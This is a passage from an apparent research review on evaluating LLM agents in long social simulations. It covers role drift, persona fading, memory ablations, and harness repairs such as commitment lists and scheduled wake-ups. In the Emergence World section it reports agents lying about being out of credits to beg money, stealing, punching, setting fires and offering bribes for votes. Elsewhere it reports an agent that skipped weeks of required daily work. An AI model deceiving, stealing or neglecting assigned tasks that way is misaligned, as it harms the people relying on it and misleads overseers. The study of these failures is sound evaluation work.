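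Among the ruthless characters, boundaries that protect others rose by two at thresholds 40 and 80 but did not rise at 150. The increase might be the model's training showing through the persona, a reaction to hardship, or a reaction to a prompt that places two versions of the self side by side. Only a run without assigned characters could separate these explanations, and Ng and colleagues haven't done one yet.

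They also note that all the agents ran on one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, that each threshold had only one run, that the pilot's snapshots were incomplete, and that one person made the manual corrections to the sorting. Deaths distort the results as well. In the first set of pilot runs, nine agents changed their boundaries at the lowest water loss and four at each of the higher levels. The drop is more likely due to agents dying sooner in the harsher deserts, which left them fewer chances to reflect, than to hardship making characters more stable. Hale died before his first reflection in six of his nine runs.

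### Taking over the partner's role

An agent in MicroVerse can rewrite its profile only at certain moments, but an agent can also leave its role in the middle of a conversation while its profile stays unchanged. Shekkizhar and colleagues (ICLR 2026) call one form of this "echoing", in which the agent abandons its assigned identity and starts to speak or decide as its partner would.

One study paired a customer agent with a seller agent in three settings: hotel booking, car sales and the purchase of supplies. Each agent had a private prompt that gave its role, its aims and a score for possible outcomes. The agents shared only the messages they exchanged. In one example, a customer agent that was supposed to negotiate for a room began to talk like the hotel and proposed a package. The hotel agent accepted the proposal without correcting it.

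The study covered more than 2,500 conversations across 66 configurations, which paired 22 customer models with three kinds of seller. GPT-4o read each completed conversation and marked whether an agent had left its role and, if so, which agent and in which message. Human reviewers checked 150 of these judgements and agreed with 91.1 per cent. The overall rate of echoing ranged from 5 to 70 per cent, depending on the customer model.

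| Customer's model | Conversations with echoing |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64–73% across the three settings |
| GPT-4o | 58% in car sales, 25% in hotel booking, 17% in supplies |
| Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) | 11.5% and 9.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13% across the three settings |
| GPT-5 | 2–10% across the three settings |

Models that reason before they answer had an average drift rate only slightly lower than the others, at 32.8 per cent against 37.7 per cent. The rate was almost the same at low, medium and high reasoning effort, at 32.7, 32.8 and 32.9 per cent. Vague role descriptions don't fully explain the drift, since Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate stayed at 64 per cent or more when the prompt explicitly said that the agent wasn't responsible for the hotel's success.

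Customers echoed sellers more often than sellers echoed customers. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that training data contain more examples of the company's side. A hotel clerk resembles a helpful assistant more than a demanding guest does, which would make the customer's role harder to hold. In a fourth setting, a medical consultation, echoing appeared only in GPT-5 (2 per cent), the Gemini 2.5 models (15 to 18 per cent) and the smaller Llama model (30 per cent). The researchers think the clear difference in authority between doctor and patient may protect both roles. But doctors and patients also share knowledge in a normal consultation, so it is harder to tell when one has taken over the other's role.

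In the study, 93.2 per cent of all conversations were completed, and the researchers looked for echoing only in those. The study misdescribes this figure when it says that 93 per cent of conversations ended successfully even though agents had lost their identities. Because the researchers didn't check the incomplete conversations for echoing, the figure can't show whether echoing makes failure more or less likely. It does support their practical point that a completed booking is no evidence that the customer agent behaved like a customer.

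These results come from single conversations in which each agent took at most 12 turns, and echoing began at turn 7.6 on average. No agent slept, planned the next morning or met the same partner again. Role drift is by definition a lasting change, which one conversation can't show. The rates also don't predict how many residents of a simulated town will stop acting in character within two weeks. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

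In a simulated town, the evaluator has to look at what happens after a conversation in which an agent drifts from its role. The agent may be back in its role the next morning because the harness has given the model its description again. But if the harness stores the dialogue, the agent's memory contains things it said in someone else's voice, and a later summary may present them as the agent's own opinions.

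### Why a persona fades

Many explanations of role drift start by observing that a persona is a short text within a growing amount of other text. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, measured drift without a judge. They let two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, each with its own instruction, such as "Always reply in French". To test a copy at a given round, they replaced its partner's message with a fixed question about what a tourist does in London, and a program calculated the probability that the answer was in French. They wrote 100 such instructions, each with its own automatic check.

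Across 200 conversations with LLaMA2-chat-70B, the agents followed their instructions significantly less within eight rounds. They also gradually began to follow their partner's instruction, which they had never seen. An agent told to reply in French might start to sound joyful because its partner had been told to be joyful.

Li and colleagues then looked at attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. Each of the model's attention heads spreads a total weight of 1 over all the tokens so far, and the share that goes to the instruction is

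π(t) = sum of the weights on the instruction's tokens

If attention were spread evenly, an instruction of 200 tokens would receive 10 per cent of it in a text of 2,000 tokens and 2.5 per cent in one of 8,000. In measurements from one attention head of a smaller model during 12 conversations, the instruction's share hardly changed while the agent wrote a reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. Length alone would make the share decline steadily, so the arrival of the partner's words seems to matter as well. Li and colleagues stress that they have shown only that attention and obedience fall together, and that a causal link is their hypothesis. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes later studies that found a similar decline in several other model architectures.

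*LIFELONG-SOTOPIA* (Goel and Zhu, 2025) uses a setting closer to life in a town. Pairs of characters went through 40 episodes, each a short scene in which both characters had a private goal, such as persuading the other to give to a charity. In different versions, the agents received either the full record of all earlier episodes or a summary of 200 to 300 words for each. The prompt included the character's profile in every episode.

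With full records, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 all became less believable over successive episodes and achieved fewer of their goals. GPT-4o declined fastest. People who played the same scenes scored high throughout. With summaries, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 kept nearly perfect scores, and Llama 3.1 declined much less than it did with full records.

A persona's shrinking share of the text does not fully explain why it fades. By the last episode, 39 summaries come to between 7,800 and 11,700 words. A profile of, say, 200 words would make up about 2 per cent of that, yet two of the three models still stayed in character. The content of the text must matter too. Full records contain the words of both characters, and Goel and Zhu observed agents that confused their own identity with their partner's and their present goal with an old one. A summary written from one character's point of view gives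 an agent less to mix up.

Their believability score also covers more than drift. It runs from 0 to 10, and GPT-4 deducts 5 points for each failure on a list of eight. Only one item concerns consistency with the character's traits. Others cover repeated sentences, stalling, and continuing to talk after both characters have reached their goals, so loops and overlong goodbyes could account for part of the decline. GPT-4's judgments are also imperfect. In a check of 100 episodes for each item, a human disagreed with GPT-4 on 13 about traits and on 22 about leaving promptly. An evaluator who uses the list should report each item separately.

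The harness can also lose a persona by rewriting it. Xiao and colleagues observe that in long simulations the original description of the character diminishes and the agent understands itself less well. Smallville regularly rebuilds its summaries, which creates the same risk. The evidence that summaries do damage is mixed. *ContextEcho* (2026) measures drift in long programming sessions with 23 models from 10 organisations and finds that replacing the history with a summary neither resets the drift nor makes it worse. But these sessions test the model's own assistant character, which is trained into its weights. Isabella's persona exists only as text, so a bad summary can remove details stored nowhere else.

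When the persona weakens, the partner can shape the agent's behaviour instead, as echoing and the French-speaking chatbots show. Asking agents to stand their ground may not help, since Ko and Geiping mention earlier work in which instructions to debate made personas less stable. The agent may also return to the model's default manner. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) tracks characters through long dialogues and reports declines in their knowledge, style and consistency, which were larger when the dialogue had a task to complete. In dialogues about the character itself, answers to general instructions became closer in quality to those of the same model with no persona.

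This default can shift, though. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in models' internal activations that separates the assistant from other characters, much like the vector that Jeong and colleagues used to make simulated users less accommodating. Models moved only slightly along this direction in conversations about programming and writing, but they moved far away from the assistant when a simulated user worked through emotional problems or discussed AI self-awareness. Simulated residents of a town who spend their evenings discussing grief may therefore lose the assistant's manner without coming any closer to the characters they are supposed to play. Evaluators should compare a drifting agent with its persona, its recent conversation partners and the same model without a persona to see which it now resembles.

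### The claim that long runs make agents alike

If every resident runs on the same model and every persona fades towards that model's defaults, the residents should become more alike. The evidence for this is thin, though people often repeat it as an established finding. Xiao and colleagues write in one sentence of their list of limitations that long simulations "may converge behaviors toward uniformity", but they didn't measure it. Their stability statistics compare agents' movements across repeated runs of the same day and find them very similar (a correlation of 0.94). This measures whether a run can be reproduced, not whether its residents differ from each other.

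The rest of the support is indirect. Personas fade towards the default in *Persistent Personas?*, and agents take on their partners' instructions in the experiment by Li and colleagues. Ko and Geiping describe an argument that, without a human in the conversation, a model's character settles into whichever mode its training reinforced most. None of these studies followed a population for weeks. *Project Sid* provides contrary evidence, since its agents developed specialised jobs over time.

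Agents can also have good reasons to behave alike. When the water in Xiao and colleagues' town turned toxic, hospital visits rose by 226 per cent and visits to almost all workplaces fell. A measure of uniformity would have correctly shown a sharp rise that day. Similar behaviour counts as drift only if it continues after the crisis or appears without one.

A direct measurement would use the mutual information between agents and actions, which indicates how much knowing the agent helps in predicting what it does:

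I = H(action) − H(action given the agent)

Here H is the entropy used earlier to look for loops. Suppose a town has a baker, a farmer, a teacher and a doctor, and each works only at their own job. Their combined actions have an entropy of 2 bits, each agent's own actions have an entropy of 0, and the mutual information is 2 bits. If all four divide their time evenly among the four jobs, the mutual information is 0. If each spends half the time on their own job and spreads the other half evenly over all four, it is 0.45 bits. An evaluator who calculated it for every simulated day would see it fall steadily in a town whose residents were becoming interchangeable. It does not measure how the residents speak, but the evaluator could compare their answers to a questionnaire for that.

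*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) includes this quantity, under the name "role adherence", in an index of 12 measures for teams of office agents. The idea is useful, but the paper's figures are not evidence about real agents. They include a fall in task success from 87.3 to 50.6 per cent and a median of 73 interactions before drift becomes detectable. All these figures come from Rath's own simulation of 847 workflows, in which he modelled the agents' behaviour and set the correct answers himself. He describes the work in the abstract as simulation and theoretical modelling, and in the conclusion he calls the fall in task success projected. Other passages are easy to misread, such as references to data from "enterprise applications in financial services" and to observation windows of up to 18 months.

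The comparison is also partly circular. Rath sorts the simulated systems into stable and drifted ones using an index that includes how often humans had to intervene and how often agents agreed. He then reports that the drifted systems needed about three times as many interventions and had nearly six times as many conflicts.

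## Finding the cause: memory, model or surroundings

Suppose an agent named Ben misses his Friday appointment at Ana's café and then spends a week repainting the same fence. The log may fit several explanations. The harness may not have retrieved the appointment from memory, or the model may have received it and planned something else. There may also have been nothing happening in Ben's part of town to interrupt the painting. Each cause needs a different fix, and the evaluator has to change one thing and run the agent again to tell them apart.

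| Test | What changes | What a clear difference shows | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | The agent loses part of its memory, such as its reflections | The behaviour depends on that part | Whether that part caused this particular failure |
| Hand-fed memory | One saved prompt gains the memory the agent needed | The model can use the memory when it has it | Whether a retrieval rule would have found it in time |
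| Model swap | Another model runs the same agents with the same memory | The behaviour depends on the model | Which feature of the model matters |
| New surroundings or a longer run | The neighbours, the rules, the map or the number of days | The fault needs that setting or that much time | Which of the things that changed together is responsible |

Replaying one saved prompt takes very little compute, so the first test is usually to add a memory to the prompt by hand. The other tests normally need several new runs of the town, because two runs diverge even when nothing is changed. If a change has no effect, all three runs with it will still, by chance, turn out worse than all three runs without it one time in 20. With five runs on each side, this happens one time in 252.

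### Removing part of the memory

The best-known removal test comes from Smallville. At the end of the two-day run, Park and colleagues asked each agent 25 questions, five each on self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions and reflection. The questions included what the agent would be doing at ten the next morning and what it would do if its breakfast were burning. Each agent answered under four conditions: with its whole memory stream, without its reflections, without reflections or plans, and with nothing from the stream. A crowdworker who had watched a replay of the agent's life and read its memories also answered in the agent's voice.

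A hundred raters, who had the same replay and memories, then ranked the five answers from most to least believable. The researchers converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, which extends the Elo chess rating system to contests with more than two players. The last column of the table is calculated from these ratings, assuming TrueSkill's default settings.

| Who answered | Rating | How often the full design would rank higher |
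|---|---|---|
| Agent with its full memory | 29.89 | – |
| Agent without reflections | 26.88 | about 69% |
| Agent without reflections or plans | 25.64 | about 76% |
| Crowdworker | 22.95 | about 88% |
| Agent without any memory | 21.21 | about 93% |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the agents without memory. The answers show what each part contributed. Without her observations, the animator Abigail Chen denied knowing Rajiv Patel, whom she had met. Without reflections, Maria Lopez did not know what Wolfgang Schulz might like for his birthday, although they had talked many times. With reflections, she suggested books or software for composing music.

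Park and colleagues report a gap of eight standard deviations between the full design and the one without memory. The standard deviation here is TrueSkill's uncertainty about a rating, which shrinks as more people take part. It doesn't measure how much the answers varied in quality, so the percentages in the table give a better idea of the gap.

A more serious limit is that the comparison covers only interviews. All four versions of an agent had run through the same two simulated days with a full memory, and the researchers restricted access to it only for the questions. They did this because separate runs would have diverged, making the answers hard to compare. They think the differences they found are probably underestimates, since an agent that had run without reflections throughout would have behaved differently over the two days.

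That is plausible for believability, but failures in a long run could become more or less common. An agent without plans might well eat lunch three times, like Klaus, whereas an agent that couldn't store its polite replies might be less likely than Isabella to add other people's interests to its description of itself. Finding out would require a new run with each design.

The removals were also cumulative. No version kept its reflections but lost its plans, so the 1.24-point drop between the second and third rows measures the value of plans only for an agent without reflections. Even then, the agent still had its reflections when it wrote the plans that were later removed.

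Removing memories can also point to a fault outside the memory. Yuriko, another Smallville resident, described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*. The model's training data covers the eighteenth-century economist of the same name, who wrote the book. Deleting Yuriko's memories would not remove the error and would probably make it more frequent, because only her memories contain evidence that this Adam Smith is someone else.

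### Putting the right memory into the prompt

To test whether Ben's harness lost his promise, the evaluator takes the saved prompt from which the model wrote his plan for Friday. The evaluator adds a line to the retrieved memories, such as "On Monday Ben promised Ana he would come to her café on Friday at five", and has the model write the plan 20 times. For comparison, the model also writes 20 plans from the original prompt. Any extra line might change the plan a little, so the model writes 20 more from a version with an unrelated memory of the same length.

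Suppose the café appears in one plan from the original prompt, two with the unrelated memory and 18 with the promise. The model can evidently use the promise, so the fault is in storage or retrieval. If the café appears in only four plans with the promise, better retrieval won't help much. The comparison separates two kinds of missed commitment, "stored but not retrieved" and "retrieved but not scheduled".

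In the second case, the evaluator can vary the position and wording of the line. The model might act on the promise when it comes at the end of the prompt but not in the middle, or when it is written as "Today at five Ben is due at Ana's café" but not as a report of what he told her on Monday. A harness could make either change automatically.

Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2025), in *Efficient On-Device Agents via Adaptive Context Management*, studied phone assistants that used a small model with three billion parameters. One version kept the full history of the task in its prompt. When a tool rejected a call and explained why, this agent sometimes repeated the same invalid call or made a very similar one, even though the explanation was still in its prompt.

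In their illustration, the agent has to find text files that contain the word "configuration". It enters the word in a field meant for a new file name, gets an error message that names the wrong field, and makes the same call again. The example is a composite of a pattern that recurred across runs, and they don't count how often it occurred. They think the model's attention may be spread too thinly over a long history, but say their examples don't isolate this cause.

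Another version of the agent worked from short notes instead of the full history. A separately trained part of the model condensed each exchange into a note. In one logged run, the note recorded which field was invalid, and the agent recovered after the user confirmed the request.

The scores fit the idea that less text can help. They run from 0 to 1 and are highest when an agent uses all the tools a task requires and no others. On tasks that needed several tools, with a simulated user who volunteered little, the agent with notes scored 0.69 and the agent with the full history 0.51. A third agent, which worked from a trained summary, scored 0.64, so shortening the text may account for much of the gain. But on an outside set of tasks with more fine detail, such as ticket numbers, the agent with notes used 72 per cent of the required tools and the agent with the full history 90 per cent.

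The models that run simulated towns are larger and may make such errors at a quite different rate, but the pattern also occurs in larger models. GATSim's Isabella repeated an invitation even though her prompt summarised it, and Claude Opus 4.7 sent duplicate feedback in the AI Village even though its memory contained a rule against doing so.

An evaluator can test whether a long history makes the model overlook a promise by keeping the promise and its position fixed while padding the prompt with 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 tokens of the agent's real log. If the model uses the promise less often as the padding grows, length is part of the cause. If the rate is low at every length, the model may be giving the promise little weight, and a shorter prompt won't change that.

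If an agent plans correctly after an evaluator supplies a memory by hand, that is weaker evidence than it seems, because the evaluator knows from the failure which memory matters. The harness has to choose among hundreds of entries without knowing this. One correct plan also doesn't show that Ben would have reached the café after meeting the neighbour at ten to five.

### Five towns and four models

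An evaluator who changes the model but keeps the memory can either give each model the same memory system with an empty store or give each model a copy of the same full store. Akkil and colleagues did the first in Emergence World. Each of their five towns had the same ten characters, more than 40 places and the same three memory systems. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini each ran a whole town, and the fifth town mixed all four.

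Agents in these towns constantly lose energy and die when it reaches zero. Recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with three and can earn more by pitching its achievements to the others, who vote on who receives a grant. It can also beg for credits or steal up to ten at a time. Agents can punch each other and set buildings on fire, although the tools for this are described as criminal. At the town hall they vote on proposals, which need the support of 70 per cent of all agents to pass and can amend the constitution or remove a resident.

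The researchers scored each town on eleven measures, which they call a deliberately partial scorecard. The measures cover order (such as successful punches, thefts and fires), how widely the agents explored, how much they published, how they labelled their relationships and how evenly they shared their credits. The table shows a selection, and some of its crime totals come from news reports. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (Angelo, 2026) gives 180 for the Grok town. *Un experiment șocant arată cum agenții AI se îndrăgostesc*, a Romanian report by Antena 3, gives 683 for Gemini and two for GPT-5-mini.

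| | Claude | Grok | Gemini | GPT-5-mini | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents alive after 15 days | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Crimes | 0 | 180 | 683 | 2 | 237 |
| Buildings that at least three agents visited | 88% | 65% | 94% | 24% | 100% |
| Standard tools that at least three agents used | 73% | 56% | 77% | 21% | 82% |
| Blog and billboard posts | 249 | 18 | 281 | 12 | 360 |
| New articles in the constitution | 32 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 15 |

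None of the eleven measures counts missed appointments, loops or role drift. But the agents had tools for adding to-do items and marking them complete, and Akkil and colleagues released the logs, so someone could compare the items added with those marked complete in each town.

Two of the towns died out, in different ways. Grok's agents fought and stole from the first day and were all dead within four days. The GPT-5-mini agents broke almost no rules. According to Antena 3, they talked at length about cooperating but didn't take the actions that would have kept them alive, and were dead within seven days.

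Forgetting can't explain the deaths, because the harness put each agent's energy level into every prompt, with a warning in capitals that it would die at zero. Either the agents ignored the warning or they lacked the credits to act on it. They cast no votes on proposals, and if they didn't vote on grants either, none of them would have earned any credits. The ledger could be used to tell which explanation is right. An agent that died with credits failed to use the information in its prompt, while one that died without any may have understood the warning but been unable to act on it.

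The Claude town kept all its residents and recorded no crimes. Over fifteen days, its agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98 per cent were in favour, leaving about seven against. On the researchers' own scale, anything above 85 per cent is rubber-stamping, although they take the number of votes as a sign of real engagement. The prompt tells agents to weigh the pros and cons and not to vote for everything. The most orderly of the five towns may therefore also have the worst case of excessive agreement. An evaluator could check this by finding proposals that some agents had a reason to oppose, such as the tax on inactive residents that passed on the first day, and looking at how those agents voted.

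The one-word labels for the towns don't always match their definitions. Akkil and colleagues define collapse as fewer than half of the agents still operating before the end of the run. That would cover both the mixed town, which had three survivors, and the GPT-5-mini town. But they label the GPT-5-mini town dysfunctional, a category that requires an intact population.

The study can't support a ranking of models, and the researchers say so. They publish one representative run for each town without showing how much the runs varied, so readers can't tell whether 683 crimes is typical or extreme for Gemini. To save money, they used cheaper versions of each company's models, including a Grok model that doesn't reason before answering.

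A few things besides the model also varied. Each model ran with its vendor's default temperature and context window, and every prompt told the agent which model it ran on. A model might behave differently if the prompt named another model, which would be easy to test.

Independent runs would be valuable because Emergence AI was studying its own platform and, Antena 3 reports, uses the results to argue for formally verified safety architectures. According to a June 2026 caption in DeepTech's *AI治理一座城市，15天会发生什么？* (2026), the first round of the experiment had ended and replays were online. No later round appears to have followed by early October.

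The memory stores began empty, so each model also produced the memories it later used. The comparison therefore combines a model's direct effect on behaviour with its effect through what it stored. Swapping the filled stores between models would separate the two effects. In a hypothetical test, models X and Y each run the same town for a week. The evaluator then copies both stores, lets each model continue from each copy for three days, and counts loops per day.

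| | Store that X wrote | Store that Y wrote |
|---|---|---|
| X runs the town | 12 | 3 |
| Y runs the town | 11 | 2 |

Changing the memory store removes nine loops a day, while changing the model removes only one, whichever store it reads. In such a town, buying a stronger model would do little to reduce looping as long as it read the old memories. If the 11 and the 3 were swapped, the result would point to the model instead.

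### Checking an AI judge against the logs

A difference between two towns may also come from how researchers counted incidents. The harness logged every punch, theft and fire but had no separate entry for lies, so Akkil and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash read all 70,489 actions from the five towns, in batches of 50, and flag any deception. They then checked every flag against the credit-transfer ledger, voting records and action log.

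| | Claude | Grok | Gemini | GPT-5-mini | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 29 | 8 | 16 | 0 | 28 |
| Confirmed | 18 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 12 |
| Not deception | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Impossible to check | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 9 |

The other 11 flags in the Claude town came from experiments in which agents announced that they would spread false claims to see how the others reacted. The researchers left open whether these count as deception.

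Most of the confirmed lies were appeals for money. An agent would tell its neighbours it had no credits left and was about to shut down, when the ledger showed it had some. One agent in the Grok town held about 15 credits as it broadcast that it was dying.

In the mixed town, fewer than half of the judge's flags proved correct when checked. The judge had marked true reports of thefts and fires as fabrications, and open offers to pay for a vote as lies. All four flags against the town's Claude agents were for such offers. Anyone who trusted the judge could have wrongly concluded that living among other models leads Claude agents to lie.

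The judge's error varied from town to town, so no single correction factor would repair the counts. The researchers confirmed 62 per cent of the flags in the Claude town, 50 per cent in the Grok town and 31 per cent in the Gemini town. The Gemini figure may reflect the number of claims that no record could settle as much as it reflects honesty.

The comparison also depends on what is counted. A lie that an agent tells to five neighbours produces five flags, and the 29 flags in the Claude town came from about six episodes. The towns also lasted for different lengths of time. The ten Claude agents lived for 15 days, or 150 agent-days, and told 18 confirmed lies, a rate of 0.12 per agent-day. The Grok agents had at most 40 agent-days in total, so their four lies come to at least 0.10 per agent-day. The Claude town therefore had more than four times as many lies, but at about the same rate.

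Even a confirmed flag shows only that a statement was false. In the mixed town, an agent called Genome tried to send a credit, but the transfer failed for lack of funds. Two seconds later, Genome announced that it had sent the credit. It may have been lying, or it may have been another agent that didn't use the error message in its prompt, and the logs aren't enough to determine which.

The audit covered only flagged actions, so it can't show how many lies the judge missed. The judge received at most 300 characters of detail for each action, some batches failed and were counted as clean, and a Gemini model was judging Gemini agents. To estimate the misses, an evaluator would have to read a large random sample of unflagged actions. Even if a sample of 300 contained no lies, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, or about 700 lies across the five towns. Sampling only messages that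 mention credits or votes would be a better use of the evaluator's time.

The same records can be used to check whether agents kept their promises. The researchers found about 25 offers to buy votes in the Grok town, but only two such deals went through across all five towns, and in one of those the recipient returned the money. No bribe for harming a third resident was completed. These numbers don't give a rate of broken promises, because an offer that nobody accepted isn't a commitment. But where an agent voted as agreed and was never paid, the ledger is enough to prove that the plan was dropped, without a judge.

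The published figures also contain errors. The audit lists 12 confirmed deceptions in the mixed town, but its ten by Gemini agents and three by Grok agents add up to 13. Flora, a Gemini agent, set 28 fires according to one table and 56 according to a narrative of the same run. Neither error changes the general picture, but anyone reusing the numbers should recount them from the released logs.

### Neighbours, rules and time

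The mixed town also tests the effect of surroundings, because it put the same models among different neighbours. The table gives the share of each model's actions that broke an explicit rule.

| Model | In a town of its own | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift and conclude that an agent's behavior depends partly on the norms of those around it. Grok's drop in rule-breaking is too large to be chance. At its old rate, the three Grok agents would have broken about 105 rules in their 2,277 actions, but they broke ten.

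But the three Grok agents in the mixed town played only three of the ten roles. In the all-Grok town, the first fight was between Blackbox, an intelligence specialist, and Anchor, a conflict mediator, and the first theft was by Flora, a resource strategist. In the mixed town, Gemini ran Anchor and Flora. Blackbox was still a Grok agent and committed nine of the ten Grok violations. A fairer comparison would look at only the three characters that Grok played in both towns, which the logs allow.

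Roles don't fully explain the rule-breaking either. In the mixed town, Gemini's three agents broke rules in 7.8, 3.1 and 0.6 per cent of their actions. Anchor had the lowest rate, although its role description includes an instruction to manufacture conflict. The other two, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the town's 237 violations, so the rate for "Gemini" mostly reflects those two agents.

Claude's increase from zero is due to one character, Kade, the risk researcher. Only three of Kade's 4,122 moves in the mixed town broke a rule. All three came on the tenth day, when Kade threatened Flora and stole from her twice after she had burned down Kade's home and the library twice each. The fires explain the change, and it didn't last, so it isn't role drift in the sense used here.

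It may not even show a difference between the towns. In the Claude town, Kade took 1,826 actions. If its neighbours were about as active, together they took about 18,000. The two Claude agents in the mixed town had one such episode per 8,168 actions. At that rate, the Claude town would be expected to have about two episodes, with a roughly 11 per cent chance of having none.

The rules of the world may have produced some of the violence. Each agent has a need called influence, and the prompt lists punching and intimidating others among the ways to restore it, then adds that physical violence is criminal. It also warns that agents who only talk and watch lose energy and influence faster. All five towns had the same prompt, so it can't by itself explain why they differed. But the models may have differed mainly in how they interpreted this contradiction, and removing the line about punching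 might considerably narrow the gap between Grok and Claude. Harness settings can have a similar effect, as the reflection-threshold experiment showed for edits to an agent's profile.

Sometimes the harness breaks the plan. The mixed town's residents proposed creating a new agent named Lux. The town hall's administrator, a language model that works behind the scenes, marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared among the characters. The survivors spent several days preparing for Lux's arrival and published a letter of welcome.

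An evaluator who read only the agents' conversations would record a failed plan and look for the cause in the agents' memories, which were not at fault. The audit of false statements even lists Lux as a fabricated agent. Whoever mentioned Lux may have been repeating the town hall's records, depending on when they did so.

Time is the hardest part of the surroundings to test because so much else changes with it. According to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* (2026), the researchers say the models were inclined to commit crimes because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. This is unlikely to be a main cause, because in the researchers' own logs five Grok agents had broken the rules by the end of the first day, while the Claude agents committed no crimes in the full fifteen days. Unlike the news report, the paper describes its observations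 as illustrations, not causal claims.

Deception in the Claude town came late. The judge flagged no actions there on the first nine calendar dates and 29 after that, so a run that stopped after nine days would have had no flagged deception. That doesn't prove that the agents changed. If a town has a constant 5 per cent chance each day of its first serious lie, a nine-day run will include one 37 per cent of the time and a 15-day run 54 per cent of the time.

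A better test is whether failures per action become more frequent as the run goes on. If they do, the evaluator has to find out what else grew over the same days. Debts, grudges, the memory store and the text in each prompt all do. Prompt length is the easiest to check. The evaluator compares the token count of the prompt at each failure with the counts for successful prompts from the same agent on the same day. If the prompts at failures are not longer, a full context is probably not the cause, and the evaluator can then examine the content of the memories.

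## Repairs and what they cost

In most of the repairs researchers have tried, the harness takes over a job that the agent's memory did badly. Code stores a date or checks a clock more reliably than a model does, but each job the harness takes over leaves less of the behaviour to the agent.

| Failure | Repair | What moves from the agent's memory into the program |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped plans | A separate list of commitments | Who promised what, and for when |
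| Dropped plans | Outside triggers | The decision about when to act |
| Loops | A monitor with milestones | The check on whether anything is getting done |
| Excessive politeness | A looser rule about replying | Nothing, since the rule stays in the prompt |
| Role drift | The original persona in every prompt | The authoritative copy of the character |
| Role drift | Separate records of goals and knowledge | Which goals are open, and what each agent has learned |
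| Drift of a whole population | A trained model of opinion | How the mix of opinions changes |

### A list of promises

In a Smallville-style harness, Ben's promise reaches a prompt only if it outscores other memories, such as notes about the kettle. A commitment list removes this requirement. When Ben accepts the invitation, the harness writes a row with the partner, place, day and hour to a store outside the memory stream. On Friday morning it adds the row to the planning prompt, regardless of the memory's score. This should prevent most misses where the promise was stored but not retrieved, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will act on a promise in its prompt.

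*E2Sim* (Gong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this design. It simulates the work and private lives of ten people, with six time slots a day. After each action, a judge model decides whether it succeeds fully, partly or not at all. The program then updates the agents' records, delivers messages and schedules follow-up events. If two agents agree today to travel next week, the program can change both agents' plans immediately and schedule the trip as an event for the agreed day.

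E2Sim also requires evidence before it closes a goal. In one example, a company can't launch its product until a bank approves, and the approval stays pending until the bank answers, regardless of what the agent writes. The memory files in the AI Village have no such check.

Neither Gong and colleagues nor the other researchers in this section describe a long simulation that compares how many promises agents keep with and without such a list. The nearest measure is E2Sim's collaboration score, for which a language model judges whether agents respect their roles, their commitments and each other's unfinished steps. E2Sim scored 93.25 out of 100, and four simpler systems scored between 92.76 and 95.92. These scores show no benefit from scheduled follow-ups. However, the score covers 26 shared activities in E2Sim and only five in the highest-scoring system, and improvements are hard to detect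 when every system scores above 90. The case for lists therefore rests mainly on how they work rather than on measured results.

A shared list can also make a simulation less lifelike. In *AgentDynEx*, Ma, Sahni and colleagues (2025) warn against a shared record of who is going to the school prom with whom. Students in a real school don't all know this, and much of the drama comes from what they don't know. Giving each agent a private list avoids the problem, because the lists can then differ.

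Someone also has to decide what goes on the list of commitments. If the program records "I'd love to, if I can" as a firm date, an agent that can't refuse invitations will soon have a calendar full of events it never definitely accepted. The list does make clashes visible, though, because when a new invitation falls on an evening that already has an entry, the harness can put that entry in the prompt before the model answers.

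### Waking the agent from outside

An agent can't carry out a plan on its list if it isn't running when the plan comes due. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of deciding when an agent runs in *ReLiveGym*. They gave single agents eight tasks lasting two weeks to two months, in which news, market prices and Reddit posts from 2026 arrive in their original order. The simulated clock moves only while the agent waits.

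With the sleep harness, the agent chooses how long to sleep, and the harness wakes it when that time is up. With the watcher harness, the agent writes a small program, for example one that searches the news every half hour and wakes the agent when a headline mentions interest rates. With the cron harness, a fixed timetable wakes the agent, which can add wake-ups but can't change the original ones.

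One agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 with the sleep harness, had to deliver a digest of popular Reddit posts every day for 30 days. It worked normally for the first week, slept for three weeks and tried to deliver the remaining digests on the last day. Its instructions explicitly required daily delivery, and the harness keeps them in the prompt even when it cuts older text to stay under 60,000 tokens, so a missing memory can't explain the failure. In the terms used for dropped plans, the agent retrieved the task but didn't schedule it.

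The table gives average scores and model costs per run, with the standard deviation between runs. The first three rows show the percentage of work done correctly and on time. In the last row, always forecasting the base rate scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 100.

| Task and model | Sleep | Watcher | Fixed schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily digest, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.4 ± 23.6 ($6.39) | 81.7 ± 28.7 ($7.28) | 95.6 ± 3.5 ($8.07) |
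| Recording company filings, GPT-5.6 terra | 23.3 ± 13.9 ($1.74) | 70.9 ± 18.1 ($6.99) | 83.1 ± 6.0 ($14.96) |
| Duties on a broker's website, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 39.6 ± 46.3 ($0.35) | 77.4 ± 30.8 ($1.07) | 85.1 ± 7.1 ($3.17) |
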